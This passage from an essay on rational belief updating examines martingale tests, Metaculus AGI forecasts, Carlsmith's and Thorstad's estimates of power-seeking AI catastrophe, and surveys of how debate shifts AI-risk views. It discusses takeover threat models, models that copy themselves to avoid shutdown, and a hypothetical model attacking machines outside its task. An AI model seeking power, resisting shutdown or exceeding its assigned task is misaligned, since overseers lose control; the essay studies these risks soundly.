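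They connect excess movement with overreacting to new evidence and neglecting what one knew before. The opposite errors, underreaction and confirmation bias, usually produce too little movement. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If the reader is like them, a year of minor news stories could move her too far, and one decisive argument might not move her far enough.

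But the movement test is poor at detecting a steady drift towards one conclusion, which is what the reader fears. In one set of simulations, Augenblick and Rabin gave simulated people a starting credence of 60% when it should have been 50%. Even with 100 series, the movement test detected the error only 6% of the time, about as often as it rejects people who make no errors. Testing whether the average change was zero detected it 52% of the time. For people who overreacted, however, the movement test detected the error 62% of the time and the average only 3%.

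Neither test shows whether a person has used the right evidence. Someone who never hears half of the news, or who answers a different question perfectly, can still pass both.

### Whether a language model's first view predicts its next

A related test is whether a starting opinion predicts the change that follows. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) applied this test to language models that reason in writing before they answer. A model gets no new evidence while it reasons, but its reasoning can be trusted only if the averaging rule still holds. Over many questions, its confidence should be no more likely to rise when it starts out confident than when it starts out doubtful.

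The researchers fitted a straight line to the data:

change in credence = M × starting credence + a constant

The slope M is the Martingale Score, and it should be zero. Suppose a model starts at 80% on one question and 20% on another. With a score of 0.10, the change on the first question will on average be six points higher than the change on the second. The first might rise three points, for example, while the second falls three. He et al. call this pattern *belief entrenchment*. The model moves away from the middle, while the human forecasters made roughly the opposite error and moved back towards it.

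They tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. Each model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself, with no special instruction, an instruction to be critical of its first opinion, or an instruction to argue only for it.

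Of the 54 combinations for step-by-step reasoning, 51 had positive scores. The scores averaged 0.04 on forecasts and 0.10 on contested opinions. These figures are for a single step, so the effect can build up over a long chain of reasoning. Telling the models to think critically made almost no difference. The average score across all the experiments was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with no instruction.

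Debate did better on forecasts, where none of the 18 scores was reliably different from zero. The researchers conclude that debate reduces entrenchment in general, but their figures for scientific papers don't fit this well. All 18 debate scores for the papers were positive, and their average of about 0.14 was higher than the average for step-by-step reasoning. The two are hard to compare, though, because a step in a debate may cover more material.

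A positive score alone doesn't show that the reasoning did harm. Suppose a model's first answers are too cautious, so that it gives a 70% chance to events that happen 90% of the time and a 30% chance to events that happen 10% of the time. Reasoning that corrected this would produce a high score while making the model more accurate. The forecasting results are evidence against this explanation. In the step-by-step experiments, a score of zero was associated with forecasts slightly better than always answering 50%, and a score of 0.04 with forecasts slightly worse. This is a correlation across different models and instructions, so it doesn't prove that entrenchment caused the errors, and He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show the same relationship for scientific papers.

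The credences are also GPT-4o's estimates, not ones the models reported. The researchers had GPT-4o read the reasoning one step at a time and estimate, as an independent observer, the probability that the answer was yes. The scores may therefore partly measure how easily one-sided text persuades GPT-4o. Two human raters largely agreed with its estimates, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.72, but they rated only about 20 questions each, and one-sided text can persuade people too.

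All six models were available by the spring of 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. DeepSeek R1, the only one trained specifically to reason at length, was the least entrenched. He and colleagues did not study such models systematically, or test how any model responds to new evidence from outside.

### Moving forecasts of AI's arrival

People who follow AI often suspect forecasters of predictable drift, because expected dates for major advances seem to keep getting earlier. In January 2020 a user named Anthony asked on the forecasting site Metaculus when somebody would announce the first "weakly general" AI system, a single system that can pass a varied set of tests. The site combines its users' answers into one probability distribution, whose median is the date by which the system has an estimated 50% chance of having arrived.

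| Metaculus page of | Median | Middle 50% of the distribution | Rough chance of arrival by 21 October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 21 October 2027 | December 2025 to March 2032 | 50% |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | December 2025 to May 2030 | 54% |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | January 2026 to June 2030 | 54% |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | not shown | 50% |
| July 2026 | 3 September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 | 52% |

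The last row is uncertain because another record of the same page from the same day gives the median as August 2028. With either date, the median has not moved steadily earlier since February 2025.

A median can stay the same even when something has changed. In February 2025, forecasters gave a 25% chance that the system would arrive before the end of that year. It didn't. If they had learned only this, they should have removed that quarter of the distribution, which would have moved the median to about 2029 or 2030. The median in July 2026 was well before that, so either other news had made them expect faster progress, or different people were answering.

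The averaging rule doesn't apply to medians. Suppose a forecaster gives a 55% chance to arrival in 2027 and a 45% chance to arrival in 2040, and will soon learn which is right. Her median is now 2027 and has a 45% chance of moving to 2040, so she should expect it to move almost six years later on average, even though she is reasoning perfectly.

Her expected date does obey the rule. But Augenblick and Rabin prove that a series of expected values, however much it moves, can be suspicious only if something is known about the spread of possible outcomes. For a perfect reasoner, the squared movements of the expected date should add up, on average, to the initial variance. In the February 2025 Metaculus distribution, dates after 2200 had a 2% chance. That chance alone adds more than 500 squared years to the variance, enough to allow the expected date to move by a year 500 times.

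It is better to follow the probability of one yes-or-no claim. The last column of the table gives the probability of arrival by 21 October 2027, assuming that probability is spread evenly between the median and the next quartile. The total movement is less than 0.004, compared with an initial uncertainty of 0.25. This is very little movement, but a single series isn't enough to show that it is too little.

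The largest change came earlier. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported, in about 2023, that the median forecast for a more demanding kind of general AI had moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 in one year. It has moved much less since then. It was July 2032 in February 2025 and, according to a copy on Longterm Wiki, September 2032 in March 2026.

Judging the big jump requires knowing what chance forecasters previously gave to arrival by October 2031. If it was 10%, then under the 1/x bound they should have seen at most a 20% chance of it rising to 50%. Things with a 20% chance happen often, so the jump could have been a reasonable response to surprising progress. The same limit would apply if the rise had come in many small steps, since it depends on the total rise. Looking at forecasts for other questions about AI dates wouldn't help much,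 because the same news affects all of them.

Short-term forecasts provide a different kind of evidence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey of predictions for that year. On tests related to AI research, the median forecast was mostly right. Half of these forecasters also expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, but a good record over one year doesn't show whether that longer forecast is sound or how it will change. To test the forecasters for drift, someone would have to record their probabilities for many unrelated yes-or-no claims repeatedly until the answers were known.

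## Expecting to worry more about AI later

Some people can predict a drift in their own worries, without the years of records a forecaster may need to find one in her predictions. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes an example in his May 2023 essay "Predictable updating about AI risk". When a company releases a much better AI system, many people who had not worried about AI start to worry. Often they could have predicted both the release and their reaction.

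Carlsmith's argument applies the reflection principle. A person expects to see far more capable AI, and expects that seeing it will raise her credence in a catastrophe. If she trusts her future judgement, she should be as worried now as she expects to be then.

### Judging a model from a distance

Carlsmith wrote when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model, and his example concerns GPT-6. Suppose a woman thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart" by her own standard. She will put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and at 10% if it isn't. Her credence today should therefore be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, which is 42%.

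But if someone asks her today, she may say 10% without considering the two cases separately. Even if she separates them, GPT-6 is still far away, and she may give only a 20% chance of catastrophe if the model proves scary smart.

| | Catastrophe if GPT-6 is scary smart | Catastrophe if it isn't | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| As she judges from a distance | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| As she will judge on seeing the model | 50% | 10% | 42% |

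On its own, 18% is coherent. A problem arises if she also knows that a scary smart GPT-6 would raise her credence to 50%, because her expected later credence is then 24 points above her present one.

A person at 42% should also expect to become more worried, since there is an 80% chance that she will rise to 50%. She is like the woman in the boat who will probably pass no sign. Her likely rise of eight points is balanced by a possible fall of 32. The woman at 18%, however, is heading for a rise of 32 points that her own figures don't allow for.

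Carlsmith found this mistake in his own work. In April 2021 he released a report that estimated a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He also gave a 65% chance that developers would build the relevant kind of system by then. Since such a catastrophe requires these systems, his credence in it given that they exist was 5/65, or about 8%. He was in effect predicting that he would look at machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, and be 92% confident that they would not cause such a catastrophe. When he thought about it, he expected to be more frightened than that. If he had expected his credence to be 20% at that point, for example, his overall estimate should have been at least 0.65 × 20%, or 13%.

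The same arithmetic applies to people waiting for a respectable signal. Someone might give AI catastrophe less than one chance in a thousand because no leading scientific journal has published the case for it. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that one will, and that this would raise her credence above 1%. From that possibility alone, her present credence should be more than 0.1 × 1%, or one in a thousand, so her figure is already too low. Carlsmith points out that the 1/x bound also limits confident pessimists.

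### Whether the frightened judgement is better

The woman at 18% has to change something, but she could decide that 50% would be an overreaction and keep her 18%. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a phobia of flying, who is right to keep her current estimate. She knows that once she is on the plane, her estimate of the chance of a crash will rise sharply. She shouldn't raise her estimate now, because she would be just as frightened on a safe plane as on one about to crash. Her fear is therefore no better as evidence than the confidence LSQ produces.

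Carlsmith calls the choice between the two viewpoints a judgement call, but he usually sides with his later self about AI, because his later self will have more data and because some facts only sink in through direct experience. He had followed the research on how language models improve as they grow, and expected rapid progress, but using the models of early 2023 still shook him. His explicit beliefs had been about right, but his gut feelings had not caught up with them. He compares this to young men going to war, who would have agreed beforehand, if asked, that they would probably see friends die.

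The first reason is a good one, because a later self who has seen test results that nobody can guess today deserves deference, whatever he feels about them. The second reason is weaker, as Carlsmith's own examples show. He would trust a journalist for the number of casualties and a soldier for what a casualty means, and a credence is much more like the journalist's number. In another example, a patient looks at her scans and grasps that she is going to die. She was already certain that she would die some day, so she has changed her mind only about how soon it will happen and how much it matters to her. Close contact with a powerful AI might likewise teach someone how bad a catastrophe would be, and move her to do something about it, without giving her any reason to think it more likely.

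Another of his examples suggests that gut reactions can respond to the wrong thing. In April 2023 he opened a research paper about 25 artificial characters living in a simulated town, where they organized a Valentine's Day party. He felt more inclined to think that our own world is a simulation, though a year earlier he would have said that researchers were very likely to build something like this. He concludes that he should have had this reaction sooner. But he also wonders whether he reacted because the characters were cute and human-like, in which case he perhaps should not have reacted at all. If charm can sway gut feelings this easily, a sinister voice may also be enough to cause fear.

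A nervous flyer can judge the risk by looking up how often planes crash. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that nobody can do this for AI catastrophe, because it has no *reference class*, meaning a set of similar past events from which to take a frequency. Past events predict coin tosses very reliably. For car accidents, the estimate might vary by 20% depending on the data an analyst uses, which is accurate enough for an insurer. The choice of data matters more for geopolitical events, and human extinction caused by AI is unlike anything that has happened before.

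This counts against basing policy on such probabilities, but it also makes it hard to show that fear of AI resembles fear of flying. The best substitute may be a person's record of reactions to AI systems she has encountered. If the ones that later did harm alarmed her more than those that were merely uncanny, her alarm has some value as evidence.

### Counting the chance of relief

Carlsmith insists that a person who would defer to a more frightened later self must also be willing to defer to a calmer one, and can't automatically dismiss the calm as bias. People sometimes react less than they expected when a machine finally does what they had dreaded. Their surroundings are still ordinary, and the moment doesn't feel like the dangerous future they had imagined.

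This can change the numbers a lot. Suppose the woman at 18% realizes that a scary smart GPT-6 might reassure her. She thinks seeing it is equally likely to raise her credence to 50% or lower it to 4%, for an average of 27%. Her credence today should then be 0.8 × 27% + 0.2 × 10%, or about 24%, instead of the 42% she would get if she forgot that she might feel relieved. But she should scrutinize the calm she expects as carefully as the fear, because people get used to most things whether or not they are safe.

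A month after the essay, Carlsmith returned to predictable updating in the Future of Life Institute's *Joe Carlsmith on How We Change Our Minds About AI Risk* (2023), a podcast interview that also discusses whether AI risk is falsifiable. Someone who will count alarming behaviour as evidence for AI risk but won't count good behaviour as evidence against it has made her view unfalsifiable.

Becoming afraid after seeing a new AI system also differs from being convinced by arguments. The reader's year of study could change her beliefs a great deal even if nothing happened in the world, and the people who chose the reading list might have wanted to convince her. A new model could have been a disappointment, and people with no interest in persuading her can test it. Seeing it can therefore give her evidence that she couldn't have got from essays written before its release.

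On the other hand, the reader can check an argument more easily than a fear. If an essay convinces her, she can find the step that convinced her and show it to a critic. But she may not know why a machine unnerves her, and the company may have designed its demonstration to impress people. As with the year of study, it would help to write down beforehand what would alarm her and what would reassure her.

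### Thorstad's one in five million

Carlsmith's example of a confident sceptic is the philosopher David Thorstad, who reviewed the 2021 report and put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million. By the 1/x bound, someone with that credence should expect at most a one in 10,000 chance of ever reaching 0.2%, and at most a one in 50,000 chance of ever reaching 1%, for example in response to GPT-6.

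Thorstad did not doubt that powerful AI would arrive. Carlsmith's estimate multiplies the probabilities of six claims, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier claims are true. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) restates the claims before attacking the case for them. In the table, an "aligned" system is roughly one with the goals people want it to have. The percentages come from Carlsmith's original report and Thorstad's review of it.

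| Claim | Carlsmith | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build the relevant systems | 65% | 75% |
| There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20% |
| Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 0.1% |
| Some misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% | 30% |
| This will grow into the disempowerment of all humanity | 40% | 0.5% |
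| That will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% |
| All six | 5% | 0.00002% |

If Thorstad became certain of the first two claims, his estimate would still be only about 0.00015%, so by his own figures an impressive GPT-6 should hardly worry him. Evidence that developers can't control their systems' goals would matter much more. If he became certain of the third claim alone, his estimate would rise to about 0.02%, and if he became certain of the fifth as well, it would rise to 4.4%, close to Carlsmith's original figure.

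Thorstad's 2026 paper helps explain why he finds the danger so unlikely. The usual argument is that power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals will seek it. Thorstad replies that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument works only if AI systems want power so much that they would accept permanently disempowering humanity to get it. The training failures researchers have recorded are much milder. In one, a system that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests.

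Thorstad applies a similar objection to a mathematical argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Roughly, they show that if you shuffle an agent's values among the possible outcomes, most of the resulting sets of values favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad says he would help an old lady across the street rather than rob her. Many ways of shuffling his values would make him a robber, but his values weren't chosen by shuffling, so he didn't need luck to have decent ones, and a well-trained AI system wouldn't either.

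Thorstad also expects failures of training to become less likely as systems grow more capable and learn from more varied situations. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. Its answer was no, with sensible moral reasons. If Thorstad is right, greater capability may be reassuring, whereas in Carlsmith's example it raises the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 50%. But GPT-4o's answer is weak evidence for his view, because a model that can give the right answer may not do the right thing during a long task with nobody watching.

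By May 2023 Thorstad considered his estimate of 0.00002% too high, and he was also not convinced that estimating AI risk made methodological sense. Carlsmith suspects that this second doubt is the more important disagreement, and he has some sympathy with it. He imagines someone who is pressed to estimate the chance that the next president will be a potato. She says one in 10^50, then changes it to one in 10^40. It would be pedantic to accuse her of having received evidence ten billion times stronger than she expected. An estimate made by multiplying six guesses may not be much better considered. The estimates from reviewers of Carlsmith's report ranged from Thorstad's 0.00002% to Nate Soares's figure of more than 77%, which is nearly four million times as high.

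If the 0.00002% was never a considered credence, the 1/x bound doesn't show that Thorstad would be irrational to revise it sharply, but nobody should use the figure to dismiss the risk either. Thorstad has since argued that bold claims about the long-term future should start with very low probabilities, because there are countless rival claims and they can't all be true. On this view, anyone who wants to give one of them a substantial probability should supply the evidence. The philosopher Richard Chappell answers that people disagree about which claims are bold, and that neither side may treat its own starting point as the default. He also thinks that refusing to give a number effectively means giving the risk no weight. That seems right as far as decisions go, because someone who won't estimate the risk still has to decide whether to pay for precautions against it.

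### On seeing the model

Carlsmith left each person to decide what "scary smart" means, so two people can see the same model and disagree about whether it qualifies. Each person's earlier estimates still limit how far that person should update on seeing the model.

Suppose the woman at 42% decides that GPT-6 is scary smart. She should go to 50%, as she expected. The woman at 18% should go only to 20% if that is all she learns. To reach 50% from there, she needs further evidence that is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Suppose testers give the model a task in a simulated computer network, and it attacks machines unrelated to the task. This could be some of the evidence she needs, because it concerns what the model does as well as how clever it is, but only if she didn't already expect a scary smart model to behave like this. If she finds herself at 50% merely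 because GPT-6 is so capable, then either her 18% was too low or her fear is now too strong.

Such a result would also bear on Thorstad's view more directly than the model's intelligence would. He could fairly reply that attacking the wrong computers in a simulation is still very far from seeking permanent control over humanity. But if the model overstepped more often than earlier, weaker ones, this wouldn't fit well with his expectation that failures will become less likely as systems improve.

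People who never defined "scary smart" can also decide, after seeing the model, that it doesn't qualify. Someone who gave an 80% chance to GPT-6 being scary smart and thinks the real one falls short should drop from 42% to 10%. If she stays at 42% and starts waiting for GPT-7, she is ignoring a reassuring result that she had given a 20% chance.

### Whose estimates have changed

Carlsmith raised his own estimate before the models of 2023 frightened him, from about 5% in April 2021 to above 10% by May 2022, six months before the release of ChatGPT. In the essay, he doubts that he received enough evidence in between to justify doubling it, and prefers to say that the first estimate was wrong. Thorstad quotes a 2025 restatement of Carlsmith's argument, with the same six steps and 2070 date, but gives no newer probability from him.

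In 2023, Thorstad thought one in five million was too high, and in June 2026 he still held that the leading arguments for power-seeking AI fail. He never thought the danger depended mainly on whether capable AI would arrive, so three years of better models need not have changed his mind.

*My P(doom) is 17.42%* describes how another forecaster's estimate rose significantly in a year. The forecaster's own reasoning, based partly on a list of 11 claims, now leads to 42.22%, and the estimate after taking everything into account is 17.42%. Most of the increase came from abandoning an earlier method of adjusting the result, and only a modest part came from new evidence. The forecaster now thinks the old method had made the risk look more than ten times too small.

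Three people are too few to show how opinion in general has moved. But the two whose estimates rose attributed much of the change to a mistake in their earlier estimate. That fits Carlsmith's claim that people often fail to work out what their own beliefs imply, but it doesn't support his trust in the fear that people feel when they finally see a powerful system.

A better test would ask the same people about a possible advance before it happened and again afterwards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* contains the first half of such a test. The median expert gives a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if AI capabilities progress rapidly by 2030. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of the people alive within a five-year period. If the rapid progress happens and the same experts then say 50%, they will have to point to something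 they learned besides the speed of progress, or admit that they misjudged the risk earlier or are overreacting now.

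## What studying AI risk does to people's estimates

Researchers have asked some people about AI risk before and after weeks or months of argument. Their results are relevant to two figures the reader had to guess: a 90% chance that a year of study would convince her if the risk is real, and a 60% chance if it isn't.

### Four months of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people argued about threats to humanity. Some were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions over the next year or two. The others were experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. They made their own forecasts, then compared and revised them in teams, with prizes for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Rose Hadshar's summary gives the median forecasts about AI:

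| By 2100, AI will have caused | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| The deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| A fall in the population to below 5,000 | 0.38% | 3% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, likewise found that four months of discussion moved neither side much. They think this would be puzzling if the participants had carefully conditionalized on clues about the distant future, but less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their opinions, especially on questions where nobody will soon prove them wrong. The strongest believers in AI risk, for example, made extreme forecasts for the long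 run but not for the short run.

Keeping the same estimate isn't always a mistake, though. Someone who has already weighed an argument, and knows that clever people accept it, learns little when another clever person repeats it. But many of the participants probably hadn't weighed the case for AI risk. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander suspects that many of them had hardly encountered it before.

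Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, found the discussion spread too thinly over 59 questions. The organizers had asked each person to concentrate on at least 15. Many of his colleagues thought recent progress in AI was hype, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who thought it was a mystery how a machine could understand causes, and who became less sure of this after McCluskey pointed him to Judea Pearl's work. Other participants, commenting on the institute's announcement, recalled waiting more than a week for replies from mostly anonymous teammates. So the tournament shows that a busy online discussion changed few minds, but that discussion wasn't much like a year of reading about AI.

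### Eight weeks with the other side

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute's next project brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it for eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published the work in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The main figures below come from the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Here, an existential catastrophe means extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

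| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Who they were | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |

If each median were one person's credence, the sceptic would have multiplied his odds by 1.2 and the concerned person hers by 0.75. The concerned person's odds would still be about 200 times the sceptic's. Multiplying the reader's odds by 1.2 would raise her probability from 5% to 5.9%, but she would need a factor of 19 to reach 50%.

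Even these changes were not all due to the arguments. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of those six said it was because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, a development they could have learned about from the news.

Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the deadlock. The sceptics also expected AI to keep advancing. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 was 90%, slightly higher than the concerned group's 88%. The groups disagreed about what would happen next. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. But over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of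 at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI at 30%, not far below the concerned group's 40%.

The institute traces much of the disagreement to starting assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when a more intelligent species arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics distrusted as a way of forecasting. These look like differences in standards as much as in information. If so, a sceptic would have needed something like a conversion to reach 20%, which eight weeks of well-organized argument did not produce.

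The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds. One of the best was whether a group such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would find a system that could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average.

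It illustrates the strength of a useful crux with the example of a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and sees a 20% chance of an alarming finding. The finding would raise her estimate to 3.37%, and its absence would lower it to 0.41%. The probability-weighted average is still 1%, as the averaging rule requires, but even the alarming finding would multiply her odds by only about 3.5.

This kind of stubbornness also occurs outside AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, researchers asked scholars who had done joint research with their opponents whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated.

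### An evening at Harvard

A single talk seems to have changed some people's estimates more than eight weeks changed the sceptics'. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, spent 35 minutes answering arguments and counterarguments from Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, and then took questions from the audience.

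Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after an evening event. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded, choosing one of seven ranges. The average estimate, using the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

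| How much they had heard about the subject | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Kestin and Soares report likelihood ratios for these changes, including one of 3,734 to 1 for the audience as a whole. These ratios measure the evidence that the evening moved people's estimates, so even 3,734 to 1 doesn't give the reader the 19 to 1 she needs. Among the people who had heard a little about AI risk, nine moved up and none moved down. If a move in either direction had been equally likely, nine moves up would be as improbable as nine heads in a row, which gives a ratio of 2⁹, or 512. This is strong evidence that the evening pushed newcomers upwards, but a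 persuasive evening on behalf of a false claim could produce the same ratio.

Before the talk, people who had heard a great deal about AI risk were no more worried, on average, than people who had heard little. After it, the newcomers were more worried than the rest. Perhaps the experienced listeners already knew the arguments and had adjusted to them. But then they should have been more worried than the newcomers before the talk, unless the newcomers who came to a talk with that title were unusually worried.

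That none of the newcomers lowered their estimates also doesn't show they were irrational. They all heard the same talk, and if it was better than they expected, they could all have been right to raise their estimates, just as every passenger who hears the same announcement can reasonably expect a delay. To find a fault, researchers would need many talks by different speakers. If newcomers raised their estimates after nearly all of them, the next newcomer could predict that she would do the same, and she would face the same choice as the reader.

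People also became surer of their answers, and the newcomers' confidence rose most. Kestin and Soares rightly see this greater clarity as consistent with learning, but Nguyen warns that a satisfying story can produce the same feeling whether or not it is true.

The survey had no control group, and one of the researchers was the speaker. People who had just heard him argue that AI is dangerous may have felt some pressure to agree, though the survey was anonymous. The six-point rise is also unremarkable. The elite debaters in the persuasion experiments moved strangers by 8.3 points in a single typed conversation. The scales differ, but a skilled advocate can produce about as large a rise in an evening for many conclusions.

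### Knowing the vocabulary

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and asked how well they knew certain technical terms. One was *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation. 21% said they knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it.

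People who knew AI safety terms were more worried. Of those familiar with *scalable oversight* (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

The connection is weak, however. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. AI safety researchers, who made up 9% of the sample, could have produced much of this correlation. They knew the safety vocabulary best, and their average agreement that people overstate the risks was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Most of them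 had come through the fellowship that funded the survey. People may learn what instrumental convergence means because they are already worried enough to take a job in AI safety.

Field's survey also included an experiment that could distinguish between these possibilities. Each participant read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who described a dramatic near future. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Participants rated their agreement with the same nine statements before and after reading.

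This part of the survey was the best suited to testing whether reading causes concern, because participants received their passages at random. A difference between the groups could not have come from worried people choosing the warnings. There was a slight trend towards more concern, but not enough evidence to conclude that the readings had any effect. This doesn't show that the arguments are weak, since each passage took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per passage.

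### Who studies, who stays and who is in the room

Suppose a survey of people who had finished a long course on AI risk found that most of them were worried. Good arguments could have convinced them, but worried people might also have been more likely to enrol, unconvinced people might have dropped out, or the students might have picked up the opinions of those around them.

Choosing and leaving can produce a striking result even if nobody changes her mind. In the following example, the course teaches nothing that affects anyone's opinion:

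| | Worried | Not worried | Share worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who hear about the course | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| People who enrol | 50 | 90 | 36% |
| People who finish | 40 | 30 | 57% |

Surveying the same people before and after the course would show that the 40 had been worried all along. But the results could still mislead if the researchers lost touch with students who dropped out. Students who find the arguments weaker than they expected have a reason to stop coming, so those who fill in the second survey will tend to be the ones whose estimates rose.

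The studies so far show clear signs that worried people choose to take part. Before Soares spoke, half his audience put the danger at about 50% or higher. When Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers a similar question in 2023, without the assumption that companies would proceed unimpeded, the median answer was 5%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the institute's eight-week project, and others in the effective altruism movement referred the project's concerned participants. The movement tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members regard AI as a leading danger. According to a passage quoted in a comment on the institute's announcement, about 42% of the tournament's experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

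Another commenter on the announcement bases the argument on dropout rates. About 51% of the experts dropped out of the tournament, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The commenter suspects that the experts who remained were unusually open to strange ideas, since spending months debating the end of the world with strangers was odder for them than for people whose hobby is forecasting. That openness could explain both why they stayed and why they accepted the case for AI risk.

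One participant replied that he had kept going because he had promised to, because he wanted the world to have more forecasts, and because of the money, and he put this down to conscientiousness. Another agreed that dropouts partly explained why the two sides failed to agree, but thought other causes mattered more and wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn. Neither reply rules out the selection argument. Testing it would require finding out what the experts who dropped out believed when they left.

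In the eight-week project, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The institute thinks this is probably because people expect their peers to change their minds only for good reasons. If so, it is sensible for them to treat their peers as experts. But if everyone in a group is watching the others, this habit can keep them all from changing their minds, and an outsider who counted them as eleven separate opinions would be counting some of the evidence more than once.

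These explanations are compatible with the first, since a worried person can enrol in a course, enjoy the company and still learn from sound arguments. But they make it much less informative that students of AI risk tend to believe in it, because that would probably be true even if the arguments were poor.

### How sceptics become sceptics

The same questions apply to people who study AI risk and remain unconvinced. Superforecasters earn the title on questions that close within a couple of years. Over so short a time, "little will change" is often a good forecast, so the title tends to go to people who expect little change. That expectation may serve them badly on a question about 2100. They have also spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

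The tournament's scoring could have strengthened this influence. Because nobody can check a forecast about 2100, the organizers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say, a method called *reciprocal scoring*. The people who did this best gave much lower estimates of AI risk. Among the top fifth of AI experts, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% among all AI experts. This could mean better forecasters worry less.

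But that top fifth consisted of five people, and someone who holds a common opinion can guess it by assuming that others agree with her. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters beat the experts at this task only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and that they were no better at predicting the experts.

Later results give the sceptics a more specific reason for doubt. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, language models did much better on three standard tests than either AI experts or superforecasters had thought likely. The AI experts had given the actual scores probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44%, and the superforecasters 9%, 7% and 20%.

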